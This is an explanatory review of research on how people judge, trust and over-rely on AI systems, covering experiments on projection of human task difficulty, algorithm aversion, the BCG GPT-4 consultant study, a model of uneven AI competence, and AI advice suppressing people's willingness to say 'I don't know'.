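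Dreyfuss and Raux had one group work with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They described the same AI to a second group as a "black box", with no human references, assuming that this would reduce projection. In the Morgan group, 34% of people gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% in the black box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

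The strict version of the theory is wrong for most of these participants. Even in the Morgan group, more than half chose the division of labour that the model rules out, so they cannot have been projecting fully. The difference between the groups is better evidence for the theory. Participants' opinions of the AI on easy and hard problems were also more closely linked in the Morgan group, as expected if the framing made them think in terms of a single ability.

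Sampling error could explain much of the overuse, though. A participant who gave 15 of the easy problems to people and 15 to the AI would see the AI do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time by chance. It would then be reasonable to give the AI everything, even without projecting. So the 34% figure doesn't measure how many people project, but chance can't easily explain the gap between two randomly assigned groups.

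The mistake also made little difference to the expected score. Using the AI only for hard problems would produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for using it on every problem. Participants therefore had little reason to think hard about the choice, and a manager facing larger losses might be more careful.

These percentages come from just 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box framing also reduced full adoption but did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which set of problems was harder for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The evidence that the black-box framing reduces full adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads people to the best choice.

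### Unreasonable answers from a parenting chatbot

People can also project their own sense of which questions are similar onto AI. A chatbot may treat two questions that mean the same thing to a parent as different, and misinterpret one of them in a way no person would. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such errors with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and gives the answer stored with it. People have checked the answers, so Dewey's typical failure is to give good advice on the wrong subject.

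Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might reply with advice on whether to put the seat in the front or back of the car, or on brands of baby food. Neither reply helps, but one can imagine a person misunderstanding the question in the first way.

The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations and looked for pairs in which users asked the same thing in different words and got useless answers. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. This left five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one was much more reasonable than the other.

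The experiment had 905 participants, all of whom were parents, expecting a child, or trying to have one. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones that were reasonable for 451 participants and unreasonable for 454. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell in both groups, but the fall was 80% larger after unreasonable answers.

At the end, participants chose between a link to the chatbot, Dewey, and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. This difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choice, because only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second used the chatbot.

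This is good evidence that the kind of mistake matters to people as well as the number, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to care. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who turned away from it were rejecting a good tool. But both groups had seen a selected sample in which two answers out of five were useless, and neither could have known that Dewey normally does better. Showing that unreasonable mistakes mislead people would also require knowing whether a system that makes them fails more often on other questions, which the experiment didn't measure.

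In an interview in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux proposed using the finding to train AI systems. Developers would give more weight to the mistakes that most damage people's trust, instead of only maximising the quality of answers. This could stop people from abandoning useful systems, but it could also make the remaining mistakes more dangerous. A parent who asks about a car seat will notice if the answer is about baby food, but could more easily miss a mistake that sounds reasonable.

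### An experiment with a diagram tool

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* did not find that a tool loses more users when it fails at simple tasks than when it fails equally often at complex ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues had expected to find this difference, which should appear if easy mistakes are especially damaging.

Researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched it attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of the attempts to fail. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the other half.

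Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned $0.50 for each successful diagram. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that price paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

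Errors of any kind had little effect on bids, which fell by only 6 cents when the tool made five errors in ten instead of one. Someone who took the tool's record at face value and didn't mind the risk would have lowered their bid by 20 cents, from $0.45 to $0.25. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write instructions, or disliked gambling. Anthis and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, nearly the whole drop from one error to five, so it would have trouble detecting a modest effect of difficulty. Their result makes a large effect unlikely, but making errors on easy tasks rather than hard ones could still lower bids as much as an extra error or two.

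Other parts of the data showed some signs of an effect. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions about how useful they expected AI to be, and easy errors hurt these expectations more than hard ones did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating.

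Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's successes and failures match what a user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A tool that fails on the simplest diagrams is badly aligned with most people's expectations, but its pattern is clear because all the failures are the same kind. Users may not mind a tool that doesn't match their initial expectations if they can tell when it will fail.

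The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because both groups saw equally clear patterns. A proper test would compare these groups with one whose tool makes errors that are scattered or depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a label. Anthis and colleagues propose such a study and expect unclear patterns to put people off more than unexpected ones. If they are right, a tool that fails unpredictably on a few tasks could lose more users than one that always fails on the same few.

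Another explanation follows from the ability model itself. In the mathematics experiment, each participant saw only one result, so those who saw a failure saw no successes to offset it. In the diagram experiment, both groups saw the same number of failures, so people who saw the tool fail on more easy diagrams also saw it succeed on more hard ones, which should have raised their opinion of it.

In the earlier example, the two effects mostly cancel out. The chance that the agent is strong is 14% after an easy failure alone and 33% after a hard failure alone. If the agent fails an easy task but passes a hard one, the odds that it is strong are (5/30) × (60/20), or 1 to 2, which is a chance of 33%. If it passes the easy task and fails the hard one, the chance is 40%. The gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 7. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, it disappears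 completely, because the number of correct answers on a fixed set of tasks contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. People who projected human difficulty perfectly could therefore have made almost the same bids in both groups.

The main analysis also averaged each person's bids over simple and complex diagrams. A participant who had learned that the tool was bad at simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

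Finally, people may have become used to strange mistakes. When Dreyfuss and Raux ran their mathematics experiment in late 2023, only 24% of the participants who judged ChatGPT had ever interacted with AI. By the time of the diagram experiment, stories of chatbots failing at trivial tasks were common, and the effect of difficulty on bids appeared only among people who paid little attention to AI. This would fit an effect that fades as people learn what to expect from AI, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

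The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A single mistake on an easy task probably lowers people's opinion of an AI more than a single mistake on a hard task if they have seen little else of its work. When people see the whole record, the number of mistakes seems to matter more than the difficulty of the tasks where they occurred.

### Algorithm aversion

Long before chatbots, researchers had noticed that people are quick to give up on a machine that makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the habit of abandoning an automated adviser after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

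Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it than those who had not, and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake.

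Projection alone doesn't explain algorithm aversion, in which people react differently to the same mistake depending on whether a machine or a person made it. If people judged machines exactly as they judge each other, they would react the same way in both cases. Projection instead predicts that people will react differently to two mistakes by the same machine, depending on how easy each task is for people.

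One possible reason for this aversion is that people expect more of machines to begin with. In the mathematics experiment, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT gave it a 100% chance of being right, compared with 14% of the predictions about people. Since people who expect success learn more from a failure, one error should reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person. High expectations can also explain why aversion isn't universal. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran six experiments and found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

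These findings are consistent if people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection may also explain some of the conflict, since it can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic. Whether someone appears to like or dislike algorithms could then depend on what they have just seen one do.

People are also more forgiving when they keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three further studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They found that people would use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This helps reduce under-reliance, but it doesn't teach people where the algorithm is weak, so they may change the wrong forecasts.

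### Whether experience corrects the error

As people keep using an AI system, evidence about how it performs should gradually replace any assumptions they based on how humans perform. Experiments suggest that people do learn an AI's overall accuracy this way, but are much worse at learning its particular strengths and weaknesses.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI partners to the human ones to be about equally good at each topic.

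Participants who got no feedback thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and human partners by only 0.8. Those who got feedback adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. By the end, they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 points above equally good human partners.

Participants found it harder to learn what the AI was good at. Kelly and colleagues fitted item response models to the estimates and found that participants noticed differences between topics. But participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. After bad results, they lowered their estimates of the AI on all four topics, including two where they had been underestimating it. Even after 16 sets, their estimates for the separate topics stayed too close to the AI's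 average.

This belief in a single general ability also leads the manager in the adoption model to use AI for everything or nothing. Projection doesn't fully explain the belief, because people apparently apply it more readily to machines than to one another. Participants also used their own scores to judge how another person had done, but did this much less when judging the AI. They seem to have thought of the AI as a different and more uniform kind of mind.

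The experiment may overstate how mistaken the belief is. The researchers chose a language model separately for each topic to match the human partners, so one "AI system" could be several models. Participants had no reason to suspect this. The models also predated January 2023, and participants had little experience with anything similar.

People can learn an unfamiliar pattern quickly if the feedback is good enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a cloud of moving coloured dots, an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

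The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups saw different patterns of confidence. Participants did this well in the first and last ten of their 50 trials:

| The AI's stated confidence | Accuracy in the first ten trials | Accuracy in the last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

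People had little trouble with an AI whose confidence was consistently too high or too low, because they only had to change the level of confidence at which they began to trust it. They had much more trouble when the AI was more confident on the answers it got wrong, because they had to stop treating confidence as a good sign. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

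Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with two quantities, a person's general trust in the AI and the weight they gave to its confidence. Both changed after each trial in proportion to how surprising the result was. The people who failed to learn the reversed pattern ended up giving the AI's confidence almost no weight. They no longer took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but they hadn't learned that it signalled an error.

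Users face a similar problem with an AI that does well on hard tasks and badly on easy ones, because they have to reverse a rule that has always worked with people. The comparison suggests that many will learn that difficulty is a poor guide without learning what to use instead. But difficulty is different from stated confidence, and participants in the experiment did not have to judge difficulty.

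Repetition does not change every habit either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then reconsider after seeing an AI's recommendation. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a judgement they were confident about. This held in both early and late rounds out of 160, and whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was. The study was about how people use advice, so it can't show whether they learned where the AI was strong.

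Learning where an AI fails is likely to be harder in real work than in any of these experiments. Li and Steyvers gave people immediate feedback on every trial, and a perfect observer could have used their AI's confidence to judge 97% of its answers correctly. People usually ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves, so they notice the mistakes that look absurd but miss many of the plausible ones. Their experience may therefore strengthen the belief that an AI fails where people would expect it to.

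## Consultants using GPT-4 inside and outside its range

In most of the learning experiments, participants found out after each answer whether the AI had been right, but professionals who use a chatbot to write a report rarely get that feedback. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants in this position at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who did realistic consulting work in 2023. Some could use GPT-4, the most capable model then available.

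Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. The first worked without AI, the second had a chat tool built on GPT-4, and the third had the same tool plus a prompting overview, a set of videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

The consultants had good reason to try. They earned credit towards their annual bonus for honest effort, but the bottom 5% of performers lost that credit. The researchers also told supervisors who the top 20% were.

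### Inventing a shoe

About half of the consultants (385) invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. The 18 subtasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers chose this work to be inside the frontier, after checking that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
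|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes taken to reach the last subtask | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On average, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more subtasks than the control group (a difference of about ten percentage points), worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about a third better.

The original graders were business students, who might have mistaken fluent writing for good ideas, so the researchers also asked design students with footwear experience to grade the work. When these graders judged the creativity of single shoe ideas, the AI groups' advantage shrank to 12–14%. Across all 18 subtasks, however, they rated the AI groups 36–39% higher than the control group. The benefit seems to lie more in the complete plans than in the originality of each idea.

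A popular finding from the study is that AI helps weaker workers most. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half by 11%. These figures compare people's scores with AI to their own earlier scores without it, so chance probably explains part of the gap. One task is a small sample of a consultant's ability, just as one answer is a small sample of a chatbot's. Some consultants landed in the bottom half through bad luck and would have improved on the second task anyway, while some in the top half had been lucky.

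### The brand case

The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to choose the one brand that deserved investment and write a note defending the choice. They worked from a spreadsheet of each brand's finances, as well as notes from interviews with company insiders.

The spreadsheet was designed to look complete, but details in the interview notes changed what its figures meant. A careful reader would therefore reject the brand that the spreadsheet alone seemed to favour. GPT-4 tended to miss this and recommend the wrong brand, even when it had both the interviews and the figures.

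To create the task outside GPT-4's range, the researchers took a type of case that BCG uses in job interviews and adjusted it until consultants could solve it but GPT-4 would struggle without a lot of guidance.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the prompting overview. Consultants with GPT-4 did worse even though they had the same files as everyone else and were free to ignore it.

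Harvard Business School attributes the failures to consultants trusting GPT-4's analysis too much and following it to the wrong conclusion. The time they spent fits this explanation, since the control group averaged 38 minutes, the GPT-4 group 31 and the overview group 26, even though BCG does not reward consultants for finishing early. But most consultants with AI still chose the right brand, so they must have corrected GPT-4, guided it to the answer or worked the case out themselves.

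### Wrong answers that read better

The researchers also asked business students and BCG consultants who were not in the experiment to score each note from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The graders did not know which brand was the correct choice. Notes by the control group averaged 5.9, compared with 6.9 for the GPT-4 group and 7.3 for the overview group.

AI made the notes more convincing even when they recommended the wrong brand. Wrong notes from the control group, which worked without AI, scored 5.3 on average. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimate that GPT-4 added 1.8 points to the score of such notes, and that GPT-4 with the overview added 1.4. A wrong note written with AI would therefore typically score about 7, a point more than the average correct note written without it.

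That comparison is uncertain because only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's effect on wrong notes runs from about 0.2 to 3.4 points. The people who failed without AI may also have been weaker consultants than those who failed with it, since GPT-4 may have misled some able consultants who would have written better notes anyway. The researchers adjusted for the coherence of each person's baseline note, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this difference.

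The comparison of all the notes doesn't have these problems, because access to the tool was random. It shows that AI-assisted notes were more persuasive on average and more than twice as likely to be wrong.

This is a problem for anyone who reviews such work, because managers often can't redo an analysis and judge it partly by how well the author argues. Persuasiveness was a weak guide even in the control group, where correct notes scored only about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. A reader who trusted the more persuasive notes would have favored the group using AI, which made more mistakes. People can make a similar error when they take the fluency or confidence of a single chatbot answer as a sign that it is right, but here the wrong answer came from a qualified colleague who had apparently checked it.

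### What the prompting overview did

The overview seems to have helped consultants with the shoe task but hurt them in the brand case. Those who received it scored slightly higher on the shoe task than those who had only GPT-4, a difference significant at the 5% level, but their accuracy in the brand case was 10.6 percentage points lower.

The drop in accuracy is less certain, with a *p*-value between 0.08 and 0.10 depending on the adjustments. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 1-point gain to a 22-point loss. The overview may have reduced accuracy substantially or not at all, but it is unlikely to have raised it much.

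If the overview did reduce accuracy, it was probably because it taught people to use GPT-4 more without teaching them when it would fail. People who received the overview finished the brand case about five minutes sooner than the group with GPT-4 alone, and the statistical evidence for that difference is much stronger than for the difference in accuracy. Someone who has just learned several good ways to prompt a tool may well give it more of the work. This is a warning for organisations that rely on training to prevent over-reliance, though different training might have had a different effect.

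### What a single task can show

The sample of 373 consultants is large enough to show that GPT-4 lowered accuracy on the brand case, but that case was the only task outside the frontier, and the researchers deliberately designed it to defeat GPT-4. The result shows that such tasks exist within ordinary consulting work, but it does not measure how often consultants meet them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that using one such task is a limitation.

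Whether the tool is worth using depends on how often tasks fall outside the frontier. Suppose AI adds 1 unit of value on each task inside the frontier, and raises the chance of a wrong recommendation by 19 percentage points, the average in the experiment, on each task outside it. If a wrong recommendation loses 10 units, the tool is worth using as long as fewer than about 34% of tasks lie outside the frontier. If it loses 100 units, the limit is 5%. The experiment can't show whether a real consultant's share of such tasks is above or below either limit.

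Graders scored the shoe plans for quality, since there was no correct answer, but marked the brand recommendations as right or wrong. AI improved the writing in both cases. The quality scores might have missed factual mistakes or bad business assumptions in the shoe plans, so the study may overstate how safe it is to use AI for that kind of work.

No consultant did both kinds of work in the main experiment, so it can't show that people trusted GPT-4 with the brand case because they had seen it do well at something else. But the brand case required two skills. GPT-4 was good at writing a persuasive note and bad at finding the clue in the interviews, and consultants may have taken the quality of the writing as evidence that the analysis was sound.

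Other research suggests that this pattern also appears elsewhere. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI helped more with creating content than with making decisions. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the meta-analysis covers mostly older experiments, often with simple classifiers, and that their results vary widely.

### Why users may meet more errors than the average suggests

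Even without data, theory can show what determines how often people meet such tasks. Gans's model, in which an AI system interpolates between known points on a line of tasks, implies that people will run into the system's weak areas more often than a simple average suggests.

1. The known points lie at random along the line, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. Some gaps between neighbouring points are short and others long. The probability density of a gap of length *x* is *λe*^(−*λx*), and the average gap is 1/*λ*.
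2. A task that falls at random on the line is more likely to land in a long gap, because long gaps take up more of the line. Weighting each gap by its length gives the density *λ*²*xe*^(−*λx*), which has an average of 2/*λ*. Another way to see this is that the nearest known point lies an average of 1/*λ* away on each side of the task.
3. In a gap of length *X*, a task at distance *d* from the left end has an expected squared error of *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. The average over all positions in the gap is *X*/6.
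4. The average gap around a task is 2/*λ*, so the expected error is (2/*λ*)/6, or 1/(3*λ*). Someone who counted every gap equally would use 1/*λ* instead and get 1/(6*λ*), half the true figure.

Statisticians call the second step the inspection paradox. On the bridge with 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average rose from 5 metres to 6.8, a smaller factor than on the random line because the bridge's spans are less uneven. In general, the average gap that users experience is 1 + *CV*² times the simple average, where *CV* is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. On the bridge, *CV* is 3/5, which gives a factor of 1.36. For randomly scattered points, it is 1, which gives 2.

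Gans uses this to explain how an organisation could adopt a tool that makes its workers worse off. If the workers can tolerate an average error of *q* before the tool does more harm than good, they need a density of at least 1/(3*q). A manager who tests the system on one task from each gap will underestimate the error by half and adopt it at a density of only 1/(6*q). Between those two densities, the tool passes the manager's test but does more harm than good on average.

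### What scaling changes

Developers improve models by using more data and computing power, which Gans represents as a higher density of known points. As with the extra pillars on the bridge, doubling the density shortens the gaps without making them more even. The percentages below follow from his formulas:

| Density of known points | Average error | Tasks with more than the original average error | Tasks with more than three times the current average error |
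|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* | 1/(3*λ*) | 38% | 4% |
| 2*λ* | 1/(6*λ*) | 12% | 4% |
| 4*λ* | 1/(12*λ*) | 1% | 4% |

The last column shows why a better AI can still surprise people. If users come to expect the new average error, about 4% of tasks will always have errors more than three times as large as they expect. The third column matters more to someone with a fixed standard. Errors above the old average quickly become rare, so the model does not imply that scaling leaves users with as many serious failures as before.

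Extra computing at the time of use could also even out the errors. Gans treats a slower "reasoning" mode as a second estimate of the answer, with its own error. If that error is 1, reasoning lowers an original error of 0.25 to 0.2 and an original error of 4 to 0.8, so the larger error falls from 16 times the smaller one to four times. Gans assumes reasoning works this way and doesn't test it on real models.

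### Users who choose their tasks

The doubling depends on the assumption that tasks land at random, which is the weakest part of the argument. Real users may be more likely to bring tasks the system handles well, even if they know nothing about its weaknesses. Developers train models on text that people have written, so common subjects, which are also what people ask about most, probably have many known points.

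This could reverse the result. On the bridge, someone who spent 80% of the distance on short spans would experience an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8, or 3.2 metres, well below the simple average of 5. The simple average is too optimistic only if more than half of the walking is on long spans. But people may ask for help most often with unusual problems they can't solve themselves, and these could lie in the longest gaps. We can't tell from the model which effect is stronger, since that requires data on what people ask and how often the answers are wrong.

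Tests may not sample gaps equally either. Many benchmark designers look for questions that current models fail, which would make a benchmark harder than everyday use. Gans recognises that a system can look better or worse depending on how a test samples tasks. Either way, he is right that an average score predicts a user's experience only if the test and the user have the same mix of tasks.

The model also gives an estimate of the value of knowing where a system fails. For a given user, the harm from bad answers might exactly cancel the benefit of good ones. If this user could see each task's expected error in advance, they would use the system for about 62% of tasks. Their gain, averaged over all tasks, would be about a third of the value of perfect answers. The consultants had no such information about the brand case.

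### Causes of jaggedness

The model assumes the uneven gaps without explaining them. Several works try to explain them, mostly by looking at what developers train AI models to do.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, points to training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Automatic feedback during this training sharply raises a model's ability in and around those tasks. It is much harder to check automatically whether a brand recommendation is wise.

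*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops a mathematical theory along similar lines. It assumes that training can change the model only by a limited amount. If most of that change goes towards a few abilities, the gains in different abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. Improving one ability leaves less change available for the others, unless the abilities have enough in common for progress in one to help the rest.

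Some abilities do seem to improve together. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores for 34 models that ten developers released between 2024 and 2026. The correlation was 0.72, so each score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The slope linking the two scores was five times as steep for Google's models as for DeepSeek's, which suggests that developers made different choices about what to improve. But newer models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation doesn't prove that progress in coding helps with science.

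A small experiment provides more direct evidence that models learn mainly what their training requires. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an artificial game. In each round, a network saw four weights distributed among five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot affected a hidden switch. A high total turned the switch on, a low total turned it off, and a total in between left it unchanged. The network had to predict the next round, which depended on the switch.

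After training, a simple statistical method could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5% to 10% of the time. A person who can add up one slot can add up the others, but the training didn't require the network to learn this.

The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences of rounds their predictions were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position. They also misread totals most often near the cutoffs between low, middle and high. An average score would have hidden both weaknesses. These networks are very small compared with a chatbot, and Tsiokos says that whether the same holds in larger systems has not yet been tested.

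The way people measure progress may also keep gaps open. Gans shows that a developer who can add one known point should put it in the middle of the longest gap. Suppose a 10-metre stretch of the bridge has an 8-metre span and a 2-metre span. Halving the longer span cuts the average span a walker experiences from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while halving the shorter one cuts it only to 6.6. Either change creates three spans with a simple average of 3.3 metres, so the developer would get the same credit for both on a test that counts every span equally.

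### Whether jaggedness persists

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, write in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models perform at expert level on many hard tasks but still fail at others that most people find simple. They propose measuring a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes the systematic study of this unevenness, or jaggedness, as still at an early stage, so there is no agreed measure that could show whether models are becoming more even.

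Specific weaknesses in AI systems often disappear quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people. In 2023, humans scored 92% on these questions and GPT-4 with added tools scored 15%, but AI systems have since improved greatly. They also find lasting human advantages in long projects, unfamiliar problems and physical work, where robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. But many of their comparisons use models from 2023 to 2025, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of weakness have occurred than of how large those weaknesses are now.

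None of these works repeats the brand case with a current model. A model from late 2026 would very likely connect the interviews with the spreadsheet, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues themselves expect tasks to move inside the frontier as new models appear. The result about people may last longer. When a capable system was wrong about something they could have worked out themselves, many skilled professionals accepted its answer and presented it well. Better models should make such cases rarer, but people could then get less practice at noticing them.

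Users who have learned to avoid an AI system's weakness may not discover that a new version has fixed it. In Gans's model, if the new version improves only on tasks unlike any these users have tried, they keep using the system as before and gain nothing from the improvement.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends giving each new model any test that earlier models failed. A firm that keeps a file of tasks like the brand case can do this with little effort. But it would need many other cases, with similar clues hidden in different places, to estimate how reliably the new model detects them.

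## Accepting wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know"

The consultants in the brand case had to recommend a brand even if they were unsure. In other tasks, people can often avoid a mistake by saying they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

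### Six questions about films

Every participant saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to make up answers about them. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

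In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those who could not. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 3% and 44%.

Three larger experiments, Studies 2 to 4, also tested the effect of money. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 2 and 3 people chose whether to see the AI's advice, but in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

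| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

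In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the rate of declining to answer fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are in the paper, but they come from different experiments. The fall in declining is from the second experiment, and the fall in accuracy is an average over Studies 2 to 4. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and in that study the rate of declining fell from 17% to 1%.

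### What the wrong advice did

With no money at stake, people in the three larger experiments answered about 45% of the questions wrong without AI and 89% with it. About 26 of the 44 extra percentage points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and 18 from questions they would have got right.

Those 18 points probably overstate how much knowledge people gave up. The researchers marked generously, accepting "a car" as the vehicle one character drives and green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle, so people without AI could often get a mark by guessing. Someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" instead of writing "a car" presumably lost the mark without giving up any real knowledge.

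Most people seem to have copied the AI. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, participants asked for its advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white uniform with blue trim, would earn a mark if someone copied only the main colour. Copying every answer this way would give a score of about 11%, and the actual average was 9%.

Money made people more careful with the advice. They asked for it less often in Studies 2 and 3, and they gave more right answers in all three studies. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, so the rise in accuracy from 7% to 14% must mean that people rejected it more often. This fits earlier research showing that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, also weakens when people are accountable for accuracy.

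But financial incentives did little to make people with AI say "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would increase declining less among people with AI than among those without, but none of the three studies found this difference. Under the payment rule, answering made sense only for people who were at least 50% sure they were right. The rates in the table imply that people with AI lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, and those without it lost 3 to 7 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, so people were too willing to answer even without AI.

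### Whether people were wrong to trust it

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing this, since they never found out whether an answer was right. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right on the others. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia had some reason to expect a right answer, and 76% confidence may have been a fair estimate for a typical chatbot. Their mistake was to apply a success rate from familiar questions to questions chosen to make the AI fail.

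When no money was at stake, participants lost no more by answering wrongly than by leaving a question blank. The strongest evidence of over-reliance therefore comes from the groups that could lose money, who still declined to answer far less often with AI than without it.

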